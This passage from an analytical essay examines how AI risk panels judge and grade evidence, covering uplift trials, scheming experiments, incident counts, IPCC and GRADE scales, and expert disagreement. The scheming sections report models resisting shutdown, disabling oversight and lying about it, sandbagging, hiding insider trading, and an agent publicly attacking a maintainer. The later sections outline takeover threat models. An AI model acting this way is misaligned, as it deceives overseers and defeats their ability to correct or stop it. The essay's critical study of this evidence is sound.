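Developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 without waiting for this kind of evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for concern. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking as highly capable in this field and, according to Bengio and colleagues, called this a "precautionary approach" in the absence of "definitive evidence". Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after its tests triggered an early warning.

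Participants in the trial could use Claude Opus 4, and the trial found no clear effect. But its results are compatible with a 2.6-fold improvement, so they can't exclude meaningful help to novices. Anthropic had asked whether it could exclude such help, and couldn't, so the trial doesn't show that Anthropic worried needlessly.

Governments must judge whether the remaining doubt justifies the safeguards. That depends on the safeguards' drawbacks, including the legitimate research they obstruct, and on how much risk a society will accept. A panel can help by stating how large an effect the evidence has not ruled out.

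A synthesis should also avoid treating developers' safeguards as evidence that models help novices build weapons. "Developers added safeguards after they could not rule out that their models would help novices" is accurate. Shortening this to "developers added safeguards because their models help novices build weapons" presents an unresolved possibility as a finding. Readers can catch this error by checking whether the sentence cites a measurement or only a company's decision.

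Bengio and colleagues cite one measurement that conflicts with the trial's result. In an uplift study published by Anthropic, models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. They add that larger studies are needed to confirm such results. Researchers use harmless tasks because testing the real ones could break national security laws or the treaty on biological weapons, so even a large trial would not directly measure how much models help someone acquire an actual weapon.

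### Experiments on models that deceive

Evidence on deception comes mainly from laboratory demonstrations. Researchers typically place a model in a simulated workplace, give it a goal, add some reason to break a rule and record what it does. In one experiment, models solving maths problems received an order to shut down, and some overwrote the shutdown command even though their instructions forbade this. In another, a model managing a simulated share portfolio traded on inside information and hid this from its manager. Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after they were told to reach their goal "at all costs", then made false statements about it. Models have also sandbagged in such experiments after reading that a high test score would bring restrictions.

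Researchers call such behaviour scheming if a system covertly pursues goals its developers or users do not want. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that most of these experiments cannot show that a system is scheming. They compare the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to form sentences in sign language. When he studied the recordings, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without noticing.

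Summerfield and colleagues object that researchers rely on anecdotes. In a famous story from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, the model hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely told him it was blind so that he would do it. People who retell the story seldom mention that a human researcher suggested the website and did the browsing.

Many studies also lack a control condition, a comparison without the factor that supposedly causes the behaviour. For example, a model told both to finish a task and to shut down will sometimes finish the task instead of shutting down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying a harmless version, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. If its responses are just as inconsistent there, the shutdown behaviour comes from confusion about instructions and has little to do with self-preservation.

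Summerfield and colleagues also think the theory is weak, since researchers have not agreed on how to distinguish scheming from obedience to a strangely worded prompt. Finally, they object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which imply beliefs and desires that the experiments do not demonstrate. They say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

The criticism weakens some claims more than others. An experiment with a contrived scenario can still prove that a model is able to disable a safeguard, but it cannot show how often the model would do so in an ordinary office. If an agent deletes a company's files because its prompt resembled a story about a rogue machine, the company has lost them whether or not the agent intended to delete them. The explanation still matters for predicting what the agent will do next and for preventing it.

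### What later work adds

The most direct answer to the criticism came from the UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and his co-authors also worked. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) registered their questions in advance and ran 23 models through 11 simulated settings more than 600,000 times. In one setting, an assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant.

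Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of these settings independently. Six were strategic features, such as a threat to replace the model or the chance that a human will check its work, which should matter to a system that pursues its own ends. The other six were not strategic, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text. If models misbehave to protect themselves, strategic features should explain most of the misbehaviour, but the two groups explained about the same amount. More capable models did not respond more strongly to strategic features overall, though there was some evidence that they reacted more to a conflict between their goals and people's.

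This result does not fully support either camp. Strategic features influenced the models' behaviour, so it is not just noise. But features with no strategic value mattered as much, and plain instructions, such as a sentence discouraging acts people would disapprove of, were among the strongest influences. Järviniemi and colleagues concede that classifying features as strategic or non-strategic is a judgement call, and six other features might have given a different balance.

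Their account of the preparations is at least as useful to a panel. The first versions of the tests typically produced no misbehaviour, and they had to change the settings to get some. Doing this carelessly can create a false finding. Suppose researchers adjust a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. The threat may not explain the difference, because other changes to the tuned scenario could also have reduced misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by trying each change on randomly chosen combinations of features and models. Readers of other studies should check how many versions the researchers tried before the one they published.

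There is also evidence from outside the laboratory that the behaviour does not occur only in invented stories. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, found by searching the social network X for screenshots and shared conversations. In some, agents disregarded direct instructions, got around safeguards or lied to users.

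The case with the highest score concerned an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which had not been designed to provoke this. The case is well documented and harmed a real person, but the attack was public, not covert. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call their cases "scheming-related", a category that includes open disobedience, so shortening this to "698 cases of scheming" overstates their findings.

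The break-in at Hugging Face that summer showed that agents can seriously damage an outside company, although the agents involved were being evaluated at the time. After these events, a panel can no longer describe such behaviour as purely a laboratory finding. It could write: "In experiments and in some documented cases outside them, AI agents have broken instructions and misled users. Nobody knows how often this happens, and researchers disagree about whether the agents are pursuing goals of their own or responding to their instructions."

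### Why incident counts are not rates

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month of their search and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Determining whether agents had become more prone to misbehave would require dividing each number by how much people used agents that month, which no public source records. If people gave agents 4.9 times as much work in the last month as in the first, the rate of incidents did not change.

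The researchers checked one other explanation, that people were talking more about the subject. Posts that appeared to report such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so more talk probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But neither comparison measures use.

The count also depends on the threshold the researchers chose. A language model scored each report from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted those that scored at least 5. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which means the evidence was clear but partial, the behaviour was minor, or there was some doubt about the source. With a threshold of 6, the total would have been 182.

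Two older databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, draw heavily on news reports, which biases them towards cases that are new, emotional or deadly. An agent that quietly deletes a programmer's files seldom makes the news. The Safety Report charts OECD data showing a steep rise after 2021 in incidents involving AI-generated content. Part of the rise is surely real, but journalists also write much more about AI now, and the chart cannot show how much of the rise is due to the extra coverage.

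Medicine has long experience with this problem. In the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite as a precedent, patients and doctors can report suspected side effects of a drug. A cluster of reports is a reason to investigate, but researchers need data on everyone who took the drug to find out how often the side effect occurs. AI panels could likewise use incident records to find cases and early warnings, and use surveys, or developers' usage data where they can get it, to estimate rates.

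### When there is no record of harm

The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of recorded harm as a sign of safety without asking how likely anyone was to notice the harm. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain misuse is happening. If monitoring has a 90% chance of detecting it, finding nothing lowers the probability of misuse to about 9%. If monitoring has only a 10% chance of detecting it, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 47%.

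Monitoring of AI misuse is limited in several areas. Victims of fraud don't report it out of embarrassment, states classify what they know about weapons programmes, and developers cannot see how people use downloaded models. A sentence such as "there is no evidence that terrorists use AI to design pathogens" could therefore mean that investigators looked hard and found nothing, or that nobody outside an intelligence service could have looked. A panel should state which it means.

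Even thorough testing can miss rare failures. If a model behaves well in 300 independent test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, by a standard rule in statistics (three divided by the number of runs). That rate may be acceptable for a tool with a few dozen users. But at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and a failure that affected one in a million of them each week would affect at least 700 people a week.

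A panel should count an absence of recorded harm as evidence of safety where monitoring is good. Where it isn't, the panel still shouldn't assume harm, since a lack of records could then be used to support any fear. It can instead name the data that would settle the matter and who holds them, for example a developer's logs of blocked requests or a bank's records of fraud claims.

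## Grading certainty and putting it into words

Once a panel has judged its evidence, it has to tell readers how sure it is of each finding. It can use ordinary words such as "probably", or a fixed scale whose terms have published definitions. Climate scientists and medical reviewers have each used such a scale for years. AI panels could borrow either one, though the same studies can get different certainty ratings on the two scales.

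### How the IPCC separates confidence from likelihood

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tell authors to distinguish confidence from likelihood. Confidence is a judgement of how well the evidence and expert agreement support a finding. Likelihood is the probability that an event or outcome occurs. For example, anyone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% likelihood of landing heads. If the coin may be bent, 50% might still be the best guess, but confidence in it would be low.

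To choose a confidence level, authors first describe the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They describe agreement as low, medium or high, and then combine the two into one of five levels, from very low to very high. More evidence and more agreement should raise the level, but there is no formula for combining them, so two teams may choose different levels for the same combination. Mastrandrea and colleagues don't specify whose agreement counts. A panel that borrows the scale should state whether it means agreement among its own members or among researchers in the field.

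If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two terms without a confidence level. They should present findings with low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and explain why they include each one.

Likelihood has its own scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
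| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors should use these terms only when their confidence in the probability is high or very high, and should give a numerical range instead if they know enough. "About as likely as not" means a probability near one half. It doesn't mean "we don't know", which is what people often mean by "fifty-fifty" in conversation.

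How precisely authors state a finding depends on what researchers know. If researchers know only that something has increased, authors state the direction and their confidence in it, without a number. If researchers can estimate a range, authors give the range and, where possible, the probability that the true value lies within it.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. They also say authors should provide a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how they judged the evidence and the agreement, so that a reader who doubts a grade can look up the reasons for it.

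### How GRADE rates medical evidence

Medical researchers began developing GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) in 2000. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) describes how reviewers use it. They first define a question, such as whether a certain drug prevents strokes in older patients better than no treatment. They then rate all the studies of one outcome together, as a body of evidence. The rating is high, moderate, low or very low, and expresses how sure the reviewers are that the true effect is close to the estimated one.

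Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Observational studies start at low, according to NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, the guidance of Australia's medical research council. Reviewers then move the rating by one or two levels for each reason that applies, but never below very low. There are five reasons to lower it, and all five have counterparts in AI research:

| Reason to lower the rating | Meaning | AI example |
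|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the studies could distort the result | Programmers know that they have an AI tool and estimate their own speed |
| Inconsistency | Results differ widely and nobody can explain why | Similar experiments find that a tool helps and that it hinders |
| Indirectness | The people, the tool or the outcome differ from those in the question | A benchmark score stands in for performance at work |
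| Imprecision | There are too few data to tell a large effect from none | Nine successes among the 153 novices in the biology trial |
| Publication bias | Unwelcome results stay unpublished | A developer releases only the tests on which its model did well |

BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* lists three reasons for raising a rating, which it says seldom happens. One is a very large effect. Another is a dose-response gradient, as when people who smoke more fall ill more often. The third is that the remaining differences between the groups have probably made the effect look smaller than it is. For example, if the patients who took a drug were sicker to begin with and still did better, the drug probably works at least as well as the figures suggest.

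Indirectness matters most for AI. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of trials showing that antiviral drugs worked against seasonal flu. A panel on bird flu lowered the rating of this evidence from high to low because the bird flu virus might respond much less to the drugs. An AI panel faces the same problem when it uses a trial of last year's models to describe this year's. Outcomes can also be indirect. Doctors care about fractures, but a study may measure only bone density, which usually lowers the rating by one or two levels.

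The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* requires users to base their evidence tables on systematic reviews. The AI panels appear to write narrative reviews, so they could borrow GRADE's reasons for raising or lowering a rating but could not claim to have used GRADE.

### What the AI panels write instead

Bengio and colleagues define no scale of certainty when they describe how they produced the 2026 Safety Report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also defines none in the part of its July 2026 report that describes how it was produced, or in the executive summary. Readers of both reports have to infer from ordinary wording how certain each finding is.

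Bengio and colleagues write that adoption rates in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely remain below 10%". In an IPCC report, "likely" would mean a probability of at least 66%. Here it could mean 60% or 95%. They also call it "plausible" that AI progress up to 2030 will slow, continue or accelerate. Because the word covers all three outcomes, readers learn only that the writers ruled none of them out.

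They do better when they describe the evidence itself, for example by calling harms from AI-generated content "well-documented" but systematic data on them "limited". This is close to what an IPCC author would do. But nobody has defined these words, so the writers of another chapter might use "limited" for a much weaker set of studies.

The UN Panel relies heavily on "may". It warns that the gap between AI capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One way to test such a phrase is to substitute probabilities. Here, both "has a 1% chance of leading to" and "has a 60% chance of leading to" fit, although a government would respond very differently to each. The panel also uses "may" for hoped-for benefits and for uncertainty about a past measurement, writing that AI agents "may lead to" significant benefits and that AI "may have reduced" the work of screening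 studies by roughly 60%.

The UN Panel makes one statement about agreement for the whole report. It says the report represents "a broad consensus" among the members, none of whom has to endorse every point. (The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where they presumably meant "unanimous".) Readers therefore can't tell whether the sentence about catastrophic outcomes had as much support as the one about how many scientists use AlphaFold.

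### A worked example: AI and young workers' jobs

The UN Panel reported that young Americans' employment had declined in relative terms in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. Grading these findings involves working out what each study measured, then applying the IPCC scale and then GRADE.

The American figures come from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same firms up to June 2026. They rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or do. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the exposed jobs is 19% below where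 it would be if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs. It would be wrong to call this "a 19% fall in employment", because about half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

The headline number has changed partly because the gap grew and partly because the measure changed. Earlier versions gave 13% and then 16%, based on a statistical model that adjusted for events at individual firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer a simpler measure, by which the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. A report that described a rise from 13% to 19% would mix the two measures and overstate the change.

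For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark late in 2024 and linked the answers to official records. They compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data rule out effects larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also did not change their number of early-career workers relative to other workplaces.

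The two studies contradict each other less than the UN Panel's summary suggests, because Humlum and Vestergaard also find a decline in early-career employment in Denmark's exposed occupations. Firms that adopted chatbots did not drive that decline, which counts against AI as the cause but doesn't rule it out. Firms without chatbots might hire fewer juniors because they expect to need fewer soon, or because they lose business to competitors that use AI. The Danish records also end in December 2024, 18 months before the American records do.

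Other studies mostly find an effect in the same direction but differ on its size. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that researchers in Norway found only a slight tendency, too small to be statistically significant. Norway had Europe's highest rate of generative AI use at work in 2025, so a large effect should have been visible there early.

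#### The IPCC grade

Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to grade an effect and its supposed cause separately. The effect here is the employment gap in the United States, and I would call the evidence for it medium. The payroll data are extensive, and government records show a consistent pattern, but national surveys show a smaller gap and larger firms are overrepresented in the ADP sample. Agreement on the direction is high. Medium evidence and high agreement together support high confidence that the gap exists, although a stricter panel could defend medium confidence because so much depends on one company's data.

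The evidence that AI caused the gap is much weaker. In favour of a causal link, the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education, and they state that they have not estimated a causal effect. The Danish result also points the other way, so I would call this limited evidence with low agreement and assign no confidence level or likelihood term. Writing that "AI has likely reduced young workers' employment" would imply a probability of at least 66%, which nobody has established.

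A panel could write: "Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the United States has fallen in occupations exposed to AI relative to other occupations (high confidence). In one large payroll sample, the gap had reached 19% by June 2026. It is not clear how much of the gap AI caused (limited evidence, low agreement)."

#### The GRADE rating

GRADE rates evidence about the effect of an intervention, so the question becomes whether the spread of AI has reduced young workers' employment in exposed occupations.

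| Judgement | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | All the studies are observational | Low |
| Risk of bias | Exposed occupations differ in education and in earlier trends | Down one level, to very low |
| Inconsistency | The American and Danish results differ, but so do the comparisons behind them | No change |
| Indirectness | The American researchers know how exposed an occupation is, not which firms use AI | A reason to lower, but the rating is already at the bottom |
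| Imprecision | Both data sets are large | No change |
| Publication bias | Researchers have published null results from Denmark and Norway | No change |
| Reasons to raise | The gap is not very large by medical standards, and education could explain why it grows with exposure | No change |

The rating is very low, and the sentence would be: "The evidence is very uncertain about whether AI has reduced the employment of young workers in exposed occupations."

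The evidence on the narrower Danish question is slightly more certain. Comparing the same workers before and after ChatGPT removes many of the differences between adopters and others, so the evidence could stay at low. The sentence would then be: "Using chatbots may have had little or no effect on the earnings and hours of Danish workers in exposed occupations by the end of 2024 (low certainty)." Reviewers who use GRADE usually write "may" for low certainty and "probably" for moderate. The UN Panel also uses "may", but readers can look up what GRADE reviewers mean by it.

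Under both the IPCC scale and GRADE, the evidence doesn't settle whether AI caused the employment gap. The IPCC scale also lets a panel report with high confidence that the gap exists, while the GRADE sentence leaves the gap out because GRADE does not rate descriptions. A labour minister needs to know about the gap whatever caused it, so the IPCC scale suits this question better, though GRADE would suit an uplift study.

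### What readers understand by "very likely"

A scale helps only if readers understand it as the authors meant it. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested this with 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, such as one saying that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors meant, and the lowest and highest it could be.

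The volunteers were in four groups. One saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the IPCC's range next to each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range there. The medians below combine the first two groups, whose sentences contained no numbers, and separately combine the last two, whose sentences did.

| Term | IPCC definition in 2007 | Median estimate without numbers in the text | Median estimate with numbers in the text |
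|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Volunteers took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Without numbers in the text, the median volunteer gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same value. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The table of definitions helped only a little. Of those with access to it, 6% gave a range for "very likely" entirely above 90%, compared with 3% of those without it. Putting numbers in the sentence helped more, cutting the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%.

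Budescu and colleagues rewrote four of the sentences to get enough examples of the negative terms. This produced double negatives, such as saying it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not" become more frequent, which might have confused some readers. However, answers did not differ systematically between sentences with the same term, so the rewriting probably explains little of the result.

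A larger study, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), found the same pattern in almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, readers placed the probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC authors had intended. Printing the numbers beside the words again helped, and it made readers' interpretations more similar across languages, which is useful for a report that governments read in translation.

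Budescu also recommends changing the definitions to match how people use the words. His team derived new ranges from American answers and tested them on British and Australian ones. About 40% of estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The readers' answers were the same in both cases, so the improvement comes from moving the ranges. With the new ranges, authors would have to use different words for some probabilities.

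The volunteers were members of the public, and officials who read such reports for a living may do better. But if officials make the same mistake, they will overestimate some AI risks and underestimate others. A panel that called a catastrophe "very unlikely" would mean less than 10%, but many readers would think of one chance in three. If the panel called widespread fraud "very likely", many would think it less likely than the panel meant. The simplest improvement is to put the number in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)". These experiments did not test confidence terms, so they do not show how readers understand "medium confidence".

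### Whether AI panels should grade their findings

Many questions about AI have only one or two good studies. GRADE is designed for bodies of evidence from systematic reviews, and it has no natural starting level for a laboratory demonstration or a threat model. Most findings about severe risks would be rated "very low", so the ratings would not help readers tell them apart. The IPCC scale suits AI better, because theory, models and expert judgement count as evidence, and authors can report "limited evidence, low agreement" without assigning a confidence level. But IPCC guidance reserves low-confidence findings for matters of major concern and asks authors to explain why they include them. Much of an AI report would fall under this rule, and the explanations would take up space.

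Grades of claims about models' current abilities can also go out of date within months. A panel can handle this by grading a dated statement, such as one about "AI models available in mid-2025", which can keep its grade for years. Some grades stay the same even when the numbers beside them change. In the jobs example, the American gap grew from 15% to 19%, but neither grade had to change because the extra months of data did little to show what caused the gap.

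A more serious worry is false precision, because a label such as "medium confidence" can look like a measurement when it is a judgement reached through discussion. Schünemann and colleagues concede that GRADE does not remove the need for judgement, but cite evidence that trained raters reach reliable assessments. Nobody has shown this for AI evidence, where raters would have less training and fewer precedents. Before relying on grades, a panel could have two groups rate the same ten findings separately and publish how often the groups agreed.

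The most dangerous misunderstanding is to read a low certainty grade as a low risk. "Very low certainty that AI helps novices make biological weapons" describes the evidence, but readers can easily take it to mean "AI is very unlikely to help". A company that wanted to drop a safeguard could quote the grade accurately and still mislead a minister. In medicine, animal studies usually lose two levels of certainty because they don't reliably predict what happens in people, yet Schünemann and colleagues write that signs of poisoning in animals should still make a panel cautious. They also allow strong recommendations on weak evidence, because the right decision also depends on the stakes. Reports on AI could treat laboratory demonstrations of deceptive models the same way, giving them a low rating for what they prove about ordinary use and explaining why they still matter.

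"Low certainty" alone leaves readers to guess the size of the risk, and some will assume it is zero. Stating alongside the grade how large the effect could still be would reduce this misreading. Mastrandrea and colleagues likewise encourage authors to report improbable outcomes that would be severe or irreversible.

These objections also apply to reports without grades. A writer who chooses "may" over "will" has already judged how strong the evidence is, but readers can't see the reasons or check whether the next chapter's writers use the word in the same way. With more than 30 writers, as in the Safety Report, they probably don't. Ordinary prose can also mislead about risk, since readers can misunderstand "there is limited evidence that" in the same way as a low grade. Schünemann and colleagues say the advantage of GRADE is that it makes judgements "explicit rather than implicit". An explicit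 grade can be just as wrong as a vague phrase, but critics can identify the step they disagree with. In the example above, an economist who thinks the Danish study settles the question of cause can object to "limited evidence" and explain why.

On balance, I think the AI panels should grade their findings, but only the main ones. Bengio and colleagues open the 2026 edition with seven key developments, and grading those and the central claim about each risk would take far less work than grading every paragraph. The IPCC's terms for evidence and agreement suit this purpose best, with GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating as a checklist. A panel should give percentages only where it can explain where they come from. Its members should write down their grades separately before discussing them, and if the grades are far apart, the panel should report the disagreement instead of the average.

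## Reporting disagreement among experts

When panel members grade a finding very differently, the panel first has to work out what they disagree about. New evidence can settle some disputes, but others arise because experts use words differently or differ in which mistakes they most want to avoid.

### Four sources of disagreement

Some experts disagree because they define a term differently. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) sets out what two groups with opposite expectations agree on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who contributed to the 2026 Safety Report, expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did.

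People in this debate had been using "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in several senses. For the essay, the two groups defined it as systems that learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and that can do virtually everything humans do, faster and more cheaply. Using this definition, they agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until such systems exist, and that the world would not be normal if companies built and deployed them within the next decade.

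Experts can also read the same data differently. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the AI 2027 group that AI systems might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly even on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score with one harness therefore gives neither side much reason to change its mind. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks have poor construct validity, so a system could get top marks and still be unable to replace a programmer. The AI 2027 group accepts that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller, and it treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research. A panel can recognise this kind of dispute by asking each side which result would surprise it.

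Other disputes are about future systems. AI 2027 predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside obstacles, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold it back, though they concede that "it is more likely that we're wrong" if AI systems do begin to improve themselves. Current data can't settle this, but both sides can make dated predictions that a later panel could check.

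Finally, experts may agree on the facts and still differ on which error would be worse. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this conflict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025). A government that restricts who may build powerful models might contain a dangerous superintelligence, but if none is coming, it will have concentrated power in a few firms and left society less able to defend itself. Making models widely available has the opposite drawbacks. Evidence can show how likely each error is, but deciding which is worse also takes a value judgement, which panels should leave to governments. A panel can check for this kind of disagreement by asking experts whether they would still recommend different policies if they accepted the same probabilities.

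### The case for expecting severe risk

People who expect severe risk start from the plans of AI companies, some of which openly aim to automate their own research. In 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicted that AI would enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting models would be so capable that arguments based on the limits of today's systems would no longer apply.

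Developers also can't fully control which goals a model learns. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems' answers more convincing to the evaluators but no more accurate. Such mistakes are harmless in a game, but a much more capable system could pursue the wrong goal effectively and deceive the people who oversee it.

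Testing may not reveal the problem in time, because models increasingly recognise tests. Competition also gives companies reasons to deploy early and spend less on safeguards. AI 2027 accepts that other controls can contain weaker systems with bad goals, but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. Some of the people who worry most also compare the danger to what happened when humans arrived on new continents and drove many large mammals to extinction, mostly without wanting to.

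Experiments support several of these steps individually, but the conclusion requires all of them to hold together in systems that nobody has built yet. The self-improvement loop is still a forecast. The comparison with mammals is also loose, because people design AI systems and can test them first, which mammoths could not do with humans.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting those products, and they expect adoption to take decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes endanger people. One widely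 used tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the slow adoption of AI protects against misaligned systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owner will shut it down and redesign it. They argue that people trust a system with important tasks only after it has behaved well in minor ones, so a machine that takes orders too literally would never be given control of a power grid. They regard deception by AI systems as an important engineering problem, which developers can work on with the help of AI and by examining a model's internals. They would also strengthen defences outside the model, for example by securing critical infrastructure, because these work against human attackers as well.

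Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the question. By contrast, more observation would not remove most of the uncertainty about nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about inequality, surveillance and the erosion of democracy, which they expect to result from people using AI for their own ends.

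The break-in at Hugging Face poses a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks come mainly from deployment, because the agents did their damage before anyone had trusted them with important work. The argument from small tasks also assumes that a system behaves the same way when more is at stake, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test. But people did stop the agents, and the incident strengthens the case for the stronger outside defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They still oppose drastic intervention, and according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they set out its downsides in another essay that year.

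The two camps agree on more than their publications suggest. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. In the Asterisk essay, they agree that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI systems with human values, that current AI should not control critical systems autonomously, and that independent auditors should regularly examine frontier models. A panel could report such points with some confidence, because opponents are less likely than allies to agree merely because they share assumptions.

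### An experiment in changing minds

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out why thoughtful people differ so much about AI. They recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants for the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in other fields, and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

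In this method, called adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. For eight weeks, the participants read, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

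| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI beats humans at over 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
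| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Eight weeks of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them gave the public and political reaction to AI that spring as their reason, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well, because each group could summarise the other's case.

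The participants and researchers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions that might change people's estimates and that would mostly be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The 21.5 figure is an average over both possible answers, weighted by how likely the participants thought each was.

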